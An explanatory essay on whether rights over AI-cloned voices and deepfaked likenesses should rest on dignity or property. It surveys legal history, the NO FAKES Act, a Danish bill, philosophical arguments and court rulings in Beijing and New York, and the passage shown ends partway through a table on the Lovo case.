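# Dignity or Property as the Basis for Rights over AI-Generated Likenesses and Voices

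## What voice and likeness rights are, and the two grounds for them

Voice and likeness rights let people control how others use their recognisable voice and appearance. Many legal systems had some version of these rights long before AI, mainly to deal with photographs on packaging and in advertisements. The rights matter more now because almost anyone can use software to produce new speech in a person's voice, or new video of their face, from very little material.

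Lawyers explain why it is wrong to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission in two ways: the copy injures the person, or it takes something the person owns. The choice between these explanations affects who can sue, what people can sign away, what happens to the rights when someone dies, and how much money a court awards.

A *likeness* is a person's recognisable appearance, whether photographed, drawn or generated by a computer. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice that an AI system makes to sound like a particular person. A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-generated copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness that presents them as saying or doing something they did not say or do.

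### How the copying works

A voice-cloning system starts as a general speech model, which developers train on recordings of many speakers until it can turn any text into speech. It also learns which features of the sound depend on the words and which depend on the speaker (timbre, pitch, accent, pacing). A user then supplies a short recording of one person, and the software converts it into a set of numbers that represents how that person sounds. Without any retraining, the model can generate audio that fits both those numbers and the user's text. With a longer recording, the user can also adjust the model to the speaker, which usually gives a closer copy. A related technique, voice conversion, starts from someone else's performance and replaces the timbre, so a hobbyist can sing a song and release it in a star's voice.

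Three seconds of audio is now enough to clone a voice, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team. *OmniHuman-1* (2025), from ByteDance, showed that a single photograph and a soundtrack are enough to make a video of a person talking or singing. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, says in B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) that someone turned a picture from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

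Commercial voice-cloning services do not reliably prevent users from cloning a voice without the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports examined six of these services in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of checking for consent.

Copyright gives speakers little help. It protects a particular recording or photograph, and the person in it often does not own the copyright. Under American law, a new recording that only imitates the sounds of an old one does not infringe the old recording's copyright, however close the imitation, so a voice clone speaking new words usually does not infringe. Whether a developer may copy recordings to train the model is a separate question. Protecting the voice itself requires a legal right in the voice and a justification for that right.

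### The two grounds

A *dignity-based right* protects a person's standing, autonomy and identity. Everyone has it, and nobody can sell it outright. A *property-based right* treats voice and likeness as an asset that its holder can license, leave to heirs and, in some systems, sell. In continental Europe, China and elsewhere, the usual legal form is the *personality right*, which protects name, image, voice and honour and usually rests on dignity. In the United States, the *right of publicity* lets people control certain uses of their identity, mostly commercial ones, and courts and legislatures often class it as property.

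Suppose a company clones a well-known actor's voice for a car advertisement. On the dignity account, the company has wronged him by making him endorse a car he may despise, even if the campaign earned nothing. On the property account, it has used his asset without paying. Either account easily supports liability. Now suppose a pupil clones a schoolteacher's voice and makes her appear to insult a colleague. The dignity account still applies, but the property account is harder to apply because nobody pays to use this teacher's voice and it is hard to say what the pupil has taken. A legislature can fix this by giving everyone the property right and setting a minimum award, but the right would then protect something other than market value.

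The table compares the two grounds in their pure forms. An *assignment* permanently transfers a right to someone else, while a *licence* lets someone use something on stated terms while the holder keeps the right. A *post-mortem right* is one that someone can enforce after the person's death. A *notional licence fee* is damages equal to what a willing user would have paid for permission.

| Feature | Dignity-based right | Property-based right |
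|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Every person, famous or not, and nobody else | The person at first, then anyone who acquires it by purchase or inheritance |
| Whether the holder can sell it | No assignment; the person can only permit particular uses | Licences everywhere; assignment in some systems |
| Whether the person can withdraw consent | In principle yes, though the law may require a good reason or compensation | Only as far as the contract allows |
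| Whether heirs receive it | No; at most, relatives may defend the dead person's memory for a time | Yes, by will or under the ordinary rules of inheritance, often for a fixed number of years |
| What the claimant must prove | That people can recognise the claimant, that there was no consent, and often that the claimant's interest outweighs the user's freedom of expression | Title to the right and unauthorised use, often for commercial gain; in some places also that the identity has commercial value |
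| How courts measure damages | By the gravity of the intrusion, including distress and loss of standing | By the market: a notional licence fee, lost earnings or the user's profits |

Most of the rows depend on whether a voice can be separated from the person who speaks with it. If it cannot, no one else can own it, it cannot be bequeathed, and a person who agreed to a use last year keeps some say over it this year. If it can, it can be treated like other assets, and a buyer will reasonably expect the deal to remain binding. The difference in damages has the most obvious effect on who sues. A notional fee for an unknown person's voice may be close to zero, while an award for distress may be small compared with what a film star could have charged.

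### How the two grounds developed

In American law, the dignity ground came first. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about gossip in the press and new cameras that could photograph people without their cooperation. Courts had already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters and etchings, usually on the ground that these were property. Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed because a worthless letter got the same protection as a literary treasure, so the courts could not be protecting its value. They argued that the real principle was "inviolate personality", and that a victim should be able to recover damages for injured feelings without showing financial loss.

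New York's highest court declined to follow them in 1902. A flour company had printed some 25,000 posters bearing the portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, without asking her, and the judges held by four votes to three that she had no claim. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the state legislature made it both a misdemeanour and a civil wrong to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute protected privacy only against commercial uses, and it did not mention voices until 1995.

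A privacy right of this kind worked badly for people who wanted to be paid for the use of their image. A federal appeals court faced this problem in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Baseball players had given Haelan, a chewing-gum company, the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only a personal right not to have their feelings hurt. If so, their contract with Haelan was merely a promise not to sue, and Haelan had no right it could enforce against a competitor. Judge Jerome Frank answered that, apart from privacy, a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant that right exclusively to someone else. He called it the "right of publicity". He considered it "immaterial" whether the right was labelled property, since the label only meant that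 courts would enforce a claim worth money.

Melville Nimmer, then a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, supplied the theory a year later in *The Right of Publicity* (1954). He argued that privacy law failed celebrities because courts tended to treat fame as a waiver, because they looked for an offensive use, and because a licensee could not sue. He wanted an assignable property right. He thought it impractical to draw a line around celebrity, so he proposed that everyone should have the right, with damages depending on the value of the publicity taken. A schoolteacher would therefore have a claim, though it might be worth very little.

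German law took a different route at the same time. A 1907 statute already required consent before anyone distributed a person's picture, but there was no general right of personality until the Federal Court of Justice created one in 1954. A lawyer for Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister under Hitler, had written to a newspaper demanding a correction. The newspaper printed a shortened version among its readers' letters, as if the lawyer were just giving an opinion. The court based the new right on the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, in which Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and Article 2 guarantees the free development of one's personality. The lawyer had lost no money. He complained that the paper had presented him as saying something in a way he had not said it, which is close to what people object to in a deepfake.

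### Why most systems mix them

German law, though associated with dignity, also protects property interests, and American law is similarly mixed. In 1956 a German court considered an advertisement that used a photograph of the actor Paul Dahlke on a motor scooter without his agreement. It awarded him the fee he could normally have charged, applying a property measure to a right over one's own image. Two years later the same court heard the case of an amateur show-jumper whose picture was used in an advertisement for a sexual stimulant. It rejected a notional fee because that would imply he might have agreed to such a humiliation at the right price, and upheld an award of 10,000 marks for the injury to his personality. In a later case about Marlene Dietrich, the court let heirs enforce the commercial side of the right.

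The American states also vary. New York's privacy statute covers only the living, while other states created rights of publicity that pass to heirs, and a single lawsuit can include claims for both hurt feelings and lost fees. A label like "property" or "personality" is therefore a poor guide to what a law does for the person in the recording. Checking the law against each row of the table is more informative.

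Calling a voice or likeness right intellectual property can still affect how platforms respond to complaints. Platforms have long had procedures for copyright complaints, mainly *notice and takedown*, in which a platform removes material after a complaint to avoid liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property law. A legislator who wants platforms to act quickly therefore has a reason to call the right intellectual property, whatever they think makes violating it wrong.

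### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) would give people a national right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. It defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings in which the person never appeared and real performances whose fundamental character has been altered. It excludes sampling, remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder.

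The bill classes the right as property and lets it pass to heirs. Unlike a house or a patent, however, the right could not be assigned while the person is alive, and under the version that came out of committee, creditors could not reach it through bankruptcy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, has described the aim as a "federal intellectual property right in every American's voice and visual likeness", which combines an owner's right with a universal one. As introduced, the bill also required courts to treat it as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230.

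Senator Chris Coons introduced the NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) on 20 May 2026 with Blackburn and fourteen other senators, eight Democrats and eight Republicans in all. An older bill of the same name, S. 1367, is still in circulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 on 18 June (Manfredi, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*). The vote was unanimous, according to *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026). On 24 June the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, sent the bill to the full Senate with an amendment replacing the whole text.

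On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz did. He had voted for the bill in committee, but now said it was not ready because it might catch satire and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings and markups and was the most finished AI bill in Congress. It was apparently still pending on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, published an essay urging Congress to pass it. Lourd's argument is based on property. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) summarises it as extending existing copyright and licensing principles to AI.

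### The Danish bill

A Danish bill would add a largely dignity-based protection to the country's Copyright Act. The three governing parties and six others agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025. A document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, explains the agreement partly by the harm to performers, whose voices and appearance almost anyone can now copy, and partly by the danger to democracy when false images of people spread quickly. Neither the dignity account nor the property account quite captures the second concern, which is about the public.

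Section 73a of the Danish bill protects everyone against others sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. Another part gives performers additional protection against imitations of their performances. Neither protection requires the person to have a marketable identity. An earlier draft extended the general protection to foreign nationals, according to AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation. Injured people would have to enforce their rights themselves and could seek damages in the civil courts; the criminal provisions of the Copyright Act would not apply, according to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

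Commentators describe Denmark's deepfake legislation in different ways. World IP Review's headline, *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill*, puts it on the dignity side, while *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) presents it as a copyright-based tool for getting platforms to remove material under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both descriptions seem fair, since Stampe talks about the violation of seeing her own body and face manipulated and also about making platforms act fast.

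The bill's proposed start date has slipped twice. The October 2025 draft set it at 31 March 2026, and a later draft moved it to 1 July. In between, on 3 February, the European Commission issued an opinion on the draft (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*). Stampe did not introduce the bill in parliament until 8 October 2026, and she hoped it could take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill includes an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the exception would not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others.

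A final parliamentary vote on the Danish measure remains unconfirmed, but many articles already call it a law. Olson did so on 7 December 2026 and wrote of a "new deepfake regime".

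## The moral arguments for dignity and for property

Senator Blackburn wants every American to hold an intellectual property right in their own voice, while Zenia Stampe describes seeing her face and body manipulated as a violation. Each relies on a moral claim that philosophers and legal scholars have tried to justify. The scholars' arguments differ in whom they protect, and some protect only the famous.

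One case helps to distinguish the arguments. A man uses a voicemail from his neighbour, a retired nurse, to clone her voice without asking her. He has the clone read a poem, labels the recording as AI-generated, and plays it to two friends, who are charmed. Nobody is fooled or thinks less of her, and he never sells the recording. Most of the copies people complain about are lies, pornography or advertisements for which the person copied was not paid, all of which are wrong under almost any theory. The neighbour's case has none of these features, so any objection to it must be to the copying itself.

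### Using a person, and the "inviolate personality"

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means to our own purposes. Applied to voice clones, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
2. I use someone merely as a means if I make them serve my purpose and give them no chance to agree or refuse.
3. If I clone someone's voice without asking, I make them serve my purpose in this way.
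4. So it is wrong to clone someone's voice without asking.

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means still lets us use bus drivers as means, because they agreed to drive the bus. He also held that people have dignity rather than a price, so a person cannot be swapped for something of equal value. That gives his followers a reason both to require consent and to limit what people may sell.

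The doubtful step is the claim that the cloner uses the person. He works from a recording, without the speaker's involvement or knowledge. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) gives the example of a customer who shows a hair stylist a photograph of a stranger. The customer uses the stranger's appearance for her own ends, and hardly anyone thinks she needs permission. A Kantian has to explain why the cloner uses the speaker when the customer uses only a picture.

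Warren and Brandeis drew their principle of "inviolate personality" from old cases on private letters, which they read as protecting the writer's decision whether to publish. A face or a voice expresses a person at least as directly as a letter does, so people should also decide whether their likeness or voice is published. This argument does not depend on a falsehood or lost income. Warren and Brandeis said that neither truth nor good intentions would excuse the publisher.

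They were defending privacy, though, which they summed up as a right to be let alone. Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, points out that a deepfake's maker can plausibly claim to have let the target alone, since he needs only pictures that are already public. A defender of privacy might answer that a fake sex tape feels as invasive as a real one. Sturino replies that an unflattering biographical film may feel even more invasive, and that if hurt feelings were the test, journalists and comedians would be liable to anyone they upset. This is a good objection to a right based on how violated someone feels. It doesn't apply to a right based on consent, but such a right has little to do with privacy.

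### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a right of that kind. He starts from a case devised by Carl Öhman, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures a person has posted online, using technology that guarantees nobody else, including the victim, can ever find out. The victim's reputation, career and peace of mind are safe, but many people still think the maker has done something wrong. Philosophers call wronging someone without harming them a *bare wronging*, and the usual example is a trespasser who damages nothing.

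To explain such cases, Kirkpatrick borrows an idea from the philosopher David Owens, who argues that it matters to us for its own sake to have authority over what others may do to us and to our things. The argument is then:

1. People have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image and voice, apart from any benefit the decision brings them.
2. Someone who makes a deepfake without permission takes that decision away, by using a person's features as raw material for a performance they never gave.
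3. Taking the decision away wrongs the person even if it leaves them no worse off.
4. So an unauthorised deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else ever sees it.

His main support is an analogy in which Alan owes Beth £50 and means to pay, but Beth first steals his chequebook, forges his signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The payment is correct, yet she has wronged him, because only he had the authority to make it. Kirkpatrick compares this with a deepfake that duplicates, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and released. The deepfake reveals nothing new and gives no false impression of what the actor has done, but he thinks it still wrongs the actor, because someone else has produced a performance in the actor's name.

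This sets Kirkpatrick apart from philosophers who think deepfakes are wrong because of what other people come to see or believe. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue for a right against tampering with one's social identity, and they accept that someone who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it to himself may do nothing inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick disagrees, but he concedes an "intuition stalemate" with people who regard a private deepfake as a technologically aided sexual fantasy. He says he aims to explain the wrong to those who already feel it. This is a large concession because the private case is his best evidence that a deepfake can be wrong without being harmful.

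The cheque analogy also works less well for labelled clones. Kirkpatrick holds that a disclaimer does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible, and that forging a signature is wrong even if the bank spots it. But his examples are forgeries that were confessed or detected. If Beth had written "specimen, not signed by Alan" across the cheque, she would not have forged anything, and a clearly labelled clone is closer to that specimen. For labelled clones, Kirkpatrick has to rely on the claim that people have authority over their features as raw material.

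Kirkpatrick also has to explain why this authority doesn't forbid portraits and caricatures, and he does so by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A painter interprets the sitter through his own skill, so the picture is his statement about the sitter. A deepfake system processes the person's biometric data and generates a performance that counts as theirs. The distinction protects satirists who draw, and it answers the case of the haircut. The result for voices is odd, though, because a gifted mimic who reproduces the nurse's voice himself is depicting her, while someone who makes the same sounds with software wrongs her. Kirkpatrick can accept this, since he thinks the wrong lies in how someone makes the copy, but the person copied may care more about the copy itself.

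One attraction of the view is that consent makes a deepfake permissible, even one that harms the person who agreed to it. A patient who is losing her speech can have her voice cloned, and a film star can agree to appear thirty years younger.

### The tie between voice and identity

Voices may deserve particular care. In *The Role of the Voice for Identity and Implications for Voice Cloning*, Leuenberger (2025) argues that cloning carries a risk beyond fraud, blackmail and lost income, because several dimensions of a person's identity are connected with their voice. This connection justifies a right only if a clone can damage or take over part of someone's identity and other people have a duty to prevent this.

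Decent evidence connects people's voices to their sense of self. *When voices can be cloned* (Niu, Qi and Li, 2026) reviews brain-imaging and EEG studies in which people process their own voice differently from other voices. In the "rubber voice" illusion, people can begin to feel that an outside voice is their own when it is closely synchronised with their speech. People who speak through assistive devices judge an AI-generated voice partly by whether they recognise themselves in it.

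The evidence that cloning threatens anyone's identity is much thinner. Niu and colleagues found no study that directly examined how singers respond to voice clones. They also describe an experiment in which people were no better at detecting clones of their own voice than clones of a friend's. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a paper on social robots, advises designers to treat a cloned familiar voice as a weak cue to identity. It still opposes using such voices without explicit consent, and it argues that speakers should be able to track, update and withdraw that consent. It bases this position on the speaker's autonomy, which would justify it even if cloning had no effect on anyone's sense of self.

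### Owning a likeness

Sturino considers arguments from privacy and defamation and prefers one from property:

1. People own their likenesses as private property.
2. It violates an owner's rights to take their property without permission.
3. Someone who makes a deepfake of a person without consent takes that person's likeness.
4. So the maker violates the person's rights, and the state may legitimately step in.

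He likes the property argument for its simplicity. Defamation law requires a judgment about reputation, which can be hard to make. A fake video of someone eating beef is dull to most viewers but scandalous in some religious communities. A fake video of a celebrity having ordinary sex with their own spouse might count as harmless or as ruinous. Under the property argument, a court needs to know only whether the person consented.

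However, the simplicity comes from the consent rule, and ownership adds little to it. Kirkpatrick reaches the same rule for deepfakes without claiming that people own their faces, so the claim of ownership needs its own support. Sturino defends it by comparing people with fictional characters. Disney paid $4 billion for Marvel in 2009, largely to own characters such as Spider-Man. If a company can own Spider-Man's likeness, Sturino argues, people have at least as good a claim to their own, since Spider-Man has no feelings to hurt and no livelihood to lose. But a defender of dignity would also cite feelings and livelihoods as reasons to protect people, and these reasons don't show that the protection should take the form of ownership.

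The comparison is also awkward because Spider-Man is the product of someone's labour and a natural face is not. Sturino replies that everyone has some control over their appearance and so has mixed some labour with it. This seems weak, because a deepfake copies the shape of the face as well as the hair and clothes a person chooses. The reply works better for a trained soprano than for the nurse, who did nothing in particular to acquire her timbre.

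One could defend property without appealing to labour. People own houses they inherited, and John Locke began with the claim that everyone has a property in their own person, from which he derived their ownership of what they make. Radin (1982), in *Property and Personhood*, notes that having a property in one's person could mean literally owning one's limbs, or only being entitled to be treated as a person. On the second reading, the property argument is a dignity argument.

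Sturino acknowledges that ownership also brings complications. If one identical twin agrees to a deepfake and the other objects, he thinks the objecting twin has no claim. Newspapers print people's pictures without permission, so he adds an exception for uses that are vital to the public interest, such as showing the face of an attacker on the run. Most news photographs don't meet that standard, so either the exception has to be much wider than his example suggests, or much ordinary journalism would violate someone's property rights.

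### Labour, fame and incentives

Melville Nimmer had a more specific reason for treating a celebrity's publicity value as property. He took it as an axiom that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour unless an important public policy stands in the way. If a celebrity's marketable image is the fruit of such labour, the celebrity is entitled to its value. Later writers compared the star to a carpenter who turns a cheap piece of wood into a beautiful chair.

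Madow (1993), in *Private Ownership of Public Image*, attacks both premises. He doubts that even the carpenter has a moral right to the full market price of the chair, but he mainly disputes the idea that stars make their own fame. Some people become marketable through scandal or crime. The train robber Ronald Biggs, while a fugitive in Brazil, appeared in a coffee advertisement that joked about being on the run. Even when fame comes from real achievement, other people do much of the work of creating it.

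Madow's best example is Albert Einstein, whose American fame the historian Marshall Missner had studied. The press began covering relativity widely after observers confirmed it during the solar eclipse of 1919, and many Americans found the theory sinister and elitist. Einstein visited in April 1921 with a Zionist delegation led by Chaim Weizmann. Large crowds of New York's Jews came to welcome the delegation, and newspapers reported this as a hero's welcome for Einstein. Reporters then discovered a rumpled, funny man who played the violin, and within two months he was widely admired. Niels Bohr, whose achievements were of similar magnitude, got far less public recognition.

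Audiences can also create value that the star never intended. MGM marketed Judy Garland as the girl next door. After the studio fired her and she attempted suicide, gay men found a different meaning in her image, and a market followed. In 1982 a company sold a greetings card that put Garland's Dorothy in a gay bar. Madow argues that if anyone's labour made that card worth buying, it was her fans'.

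The usual argument for giving stars the value of their images is that they work hard on them. The actor Tony Roberts told New York legislators about a lifetime of choosing roles, turning down endorsements and paying managers 15% to screen out the wrong publicity. Madow accepts that stars do this but denies that it makes them sole authors of the result. He is probably right, and this undermines a star's claim to all the value, but it does not show that a stranger who prints T-shirts has as good a claim as Garland. On that point, Madow relies on the law's general tolerance of free riding. For example, a man who clears a swamp cannot bill his neighbours for the rise in their land values.

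Madow was writing about posters, T-shirts and advertisements, which exploit fame. Voice cloning changes the argument because a clone can exploit skills such as a singer's breath control, which the public did not teach her even if it made her famous. Niu and colleagues caution that copying a singer's timbre is not the same as copying her phrasing, vibrato and timing, so how much of her labour a clone takes depends on how good the clone is. The labour argument may therefore be strongest for people such as session singers and audiobook narrators, who have trained voices and little fame, although it was never meant for them.

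The argument from incentives rests on benefits to society rather than on what stars deserve. It holds that society benefits from performances and inventions, and that people will put more effort into them if they control the income from their identities. Chief Justice Rose Bird of California argued this way in her dissent in *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures*, a dispute over whether Bela Lugosi's heirs or the studio controlled the licensing of his likeness as Count Dracula for merchandise. Madow complained that defenders of publicity rights took little interest in justifying them, and he found no evidence for the incentive argument. Endorsements are a sideline for people who are already well paid. In 1992, 273 baseball players had salaries above $1 million, and a star quarterback would not quit because someone sold his poster. A struggling actor earns nothing from the right. The right might even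 reduce output, since stars who can live on coffee commercials need not act again. Madow admitted that nobody knows the size of these effects.

Madow's reasoning depends on celebrities' main income being safe. Without a right of publicity, he wrote, they could still earn as much as before from performing. That income is no longer secure if a clone can narrate the audiobook. Madow allowed that the law might step in when free riding threatens to destroy someone's livelihood, and by that standard some performers may now qualify. The evidence so far mostly shows that performers are worried. Niu and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, a British royalty society, in which 79% were concerned about competition from AI-generated music and 76% thought AI could harm creators' livelihoods. Those answers concern AI in music generally, and they do not show that anyone has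 stopped performing. If performers kept working at the same rate however often people cloned them, the incentive argument would give them no claim.

### Property bound up with the person

Radin takes a position between the dignity and property arguments. She distinguishes *fungible* property, which its holder would willingly exchange for something of equal market value, from *personal* property, which has become part of how its holder lives as a particular person. For example, insurance money makes up for the loss of a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but not of one stolen from someone who has worn it through a marriage. She measures the bond between holder and object by the pain of a loss that no replacement can relieve, and argues that personal property has a stronger claim to protection than fungible property.

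A voice looks like an extreme case of personal property, perhaps too personal to be property at all. Radin observes that we usually think of property as something outside ourselves. Hair becomes property once a wigmaker has it, and blood once a donor has given it, but it sounds odd to say that people own their hair or blood while it is still part of their bodies. In *Reinterpreting Property*, she holds that some things, such as bodily integrity, are so personal that they should not count as property.

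On this approach, a voice might be too personal to own, while a recording or a voice model is an ordinary asset that a studio can buy. That matches how people treat recordings, but the comparison with blood fails for voice models. Listeners keep attributing a model's new speech to the person it came from, so it never becomes fully separate from her, whereas nobody who hears a transfusion patient speak thinks of the donor.

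Radin also needs a way to tell healthy attachments from unhealthy ones, since a shoe fetishist may suffer as much from a theft as a widow does. She relies on moral consensus, but Schnably objects in *Property and Pragmatism* that no such consensus exists. The objection may matter less for voices, because hardly anyone thinks it unhealthy to be attached to one's own voice, though people disagree much more about whether selling it is healthy.

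Some writers also doubt that a single person should hold the right. *Does the Voice Have a Body?* proposes understanding voice as a shared obligation, and *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) spreads authority over AI copies, mainly those of the dead, among several people.

### Selling the self and stopping a willing seller

Critics of property worry that if a voice is an ordinary asset, its owner can sell it outright, and the buyer can then make her appear to say whatever he likes for the rest of her life. Payment does not obviously make this acceptable. Sturino himself cites the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who argued that a gross invasion of privacy remains one even when the victim has received the full price she asked. Some people also do not want to sell at all. *Voice Alienability in the Age of AI* (4TU.Ethics and Technology, 2025) reports that OpenAI approached Scarlett Johansson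 about voicing ChatGPT and she declined. A voice very like hers appeared anyway. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor, and it withdrew the voice after she objected. A fee would not have satisfied her wish not to take part.

Defenders of property can answer that ownership need not include every power of sale. The NO FAKES Act would call the right property and still forbid people from assigning it during their lifetime. This works as legal drafting but is less satisfying as philosophy, because nothing in the idea of ownership explains the ban. Sturino says that people can waive or forfeit a property right in their likeness like any other property right. Anyone who wants to stop them needs a reason from outside the idea of ownership, most obviously dignity.

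Dignity has the opposite problem, since it can override people who know what they want. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on dwarf-throwing at a nightclub because it offended human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man being thrown, wore protective gear, earned his living this way and wanted to continue. A voice actor who needs the money might similarly object to a law that stops her selling her voice for a large sum. Critics add that "dignity" is vague enough for judges to read their own tastes into it.

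The best reply to the charge of paternalism is to say which kind of dignity one means. The French court treated dignity as a standard that people must live up to, whatever they want. Kirkpatrick is concerned with a person's authority to decide, so on his view a willing seller wrongs nobody and the buyer doesn't wrong her. This answers the charge, but it also removes the easy argument against outright sale. The remaining argument is that the actor cannot foresee what a buyer will generate with her voice in twenty years, and by selling everything now she gives up the authority that the right was supposed to protect. This seems a fair reason to limit very broad or permanent deals, but it is a poor reason to stop her from selling a great deal of work at a good price.

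### What is wrong with the neighbour's clone

The arguments give quite different answers about the nurse whose neighbour cloned her voice to read a poem.

| Argument | What, if anything, he did wrong |
|---|---|
| Kant on using people merely as means | He gave her no chance to refuse, if copying a voice counts as using the person |
| Warren and Brandeis on inviolate personality | Little, while only two friends have heard it; if he published it, he would take away her choice whether to appear in public |
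| The tie between voice and identity | Nothing, unless the clone disturbs her sense of herself or how others know her |
| Kirkpatrick on authority | He made a decision that belonged to her, and neither the flattery nor the label changes that |
| Sturino on ownership | He used her property without permission, at least once he played it to others; Sturino leaves purely private copies open |
| Labour invested in a persona | Nothing; she built no persona, and he copied no trained skill |
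| Incentives | Nothing; she will go on leaving voicemails |
| Radin on personal property | Possibly something, since her voice is as personal as anything she has, but she has not lost it |

The answers do not divide along the line between dignity and property. Kirkpatrick, who defends authority, and Sturino, who defends ownership, agree that the neighbour should have asked. The arguments from labour and incentives best explain why a film star should get paid, but they give the nurse no claim. A legislator who wants a property right for everyone must therefore base it on each person's authority over their own voice rather than on market value. Kirkpatrick suggests that Sturino's property right and his own account fit together, because much of the value of owning something lies in having authority over it.

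Whether the neighbour wronged her then depends on whether that authority matters when nothing else is at stake. A sceptic will say that she has lost nothing, since he can use her voice without depriving her of it. Kirkpatrick can answer that a harmless trespasser also leaves the house as he found it, yet still wrongs the owner. Neither side can persuade the other, but he probably did her a small wrong, since he could easily have texted her to ask. That calls more clearly for an apology, and for deleting the file if she wants, than for damages.

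A man who can make her voice read a poem can also make it say anything else, including instructions to her bank. She therefore has good reason to want a say in how her voice is used, even if the poem itself did her no wrong.

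## How courts treat a cloned voice

Most people who have sued over cloned voices are performers, and the cloners usually had recordings the performers had been paid to make. Courts in Beijing, New York and Berlin have each issued a reasoned decision in such a dispute. The Beijing and Berlin courts applied personality rights. The New York court applied the state's 1903 privacy statute, which now covers voices. Lawyers often treat this statute as New York's right of publicity.

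### An audiobook narrator in Beijing

A Chinese voice artist surnamed Yin learned that several apps carried recordings in her voice that she had never made. She traced them to a text-to-speech product on an online platform, and the Beijing Internet Court decided her case in April 2024.

Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company passed the recordings to a software company and allowed it to use and modify them commercially. The software company built a synthetic voice from Yin's recordings alone and sold it through a cloud service. A reseller bought access to the voice for the platform where Yin found it. She sued all five companies and asked for an apology, 500,000 yuan for financial loss and 100,000 yuan for distress.

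China's Civil Code applies its rules on a person's likeness to the voice as well. The law protects a likeness if people can recognise the person in it, so the court asked whether the public, or the relevant part of it, could connect the synthetic voice with Yin by its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. The judges compared the two voices and found them highly consistent. The companies' best defence was the chain of contracts, which did give the software company rights in the recordings. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others turn the speaker's voice into an AI product, which only Yin could permit.

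The court ordered the platform and the software company to apologise. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) in damages. The platform, the cloud service and the reseller owed no damages because they had not been at fault. In setting the sum, the court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played this one. China's Supreme People's Court later published the decision as a model case.

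### Two voice actors in New York

The American dispute began on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, where anonymous buyers hired the voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman in 2019 and 2020 to read scripts. Sage received $400 to read what her buyer described as internal test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 after his buyer assured him that the recordings were for research only. Both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices by subscription. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast partly narrated by a voice that sounded like Lehrman's, and found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

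These are the actors' allegations, which Judge Paul Oetken had to assume were true because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the lawsuit before the court heard any evidence. His opinion, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), decides only which claims the law allows.

| Claim | Ruling in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law (use of a voice for advertising or trade without written consent) | Goes ahead | The statute covers digital copies of a living person's voice |
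| State consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights, which it may not have had |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The messages on Fiverr limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording, which Lovo played to investors | Goes ahead | Lovo copied the actual sounds |
| Copyright in the cloned speech | Dismissed | New sounds that imitate a recording do not infringe it |
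| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors sell their voices as a service and do not use them as a brand |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Conversion (the civil claim for taking someone's property) and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims |

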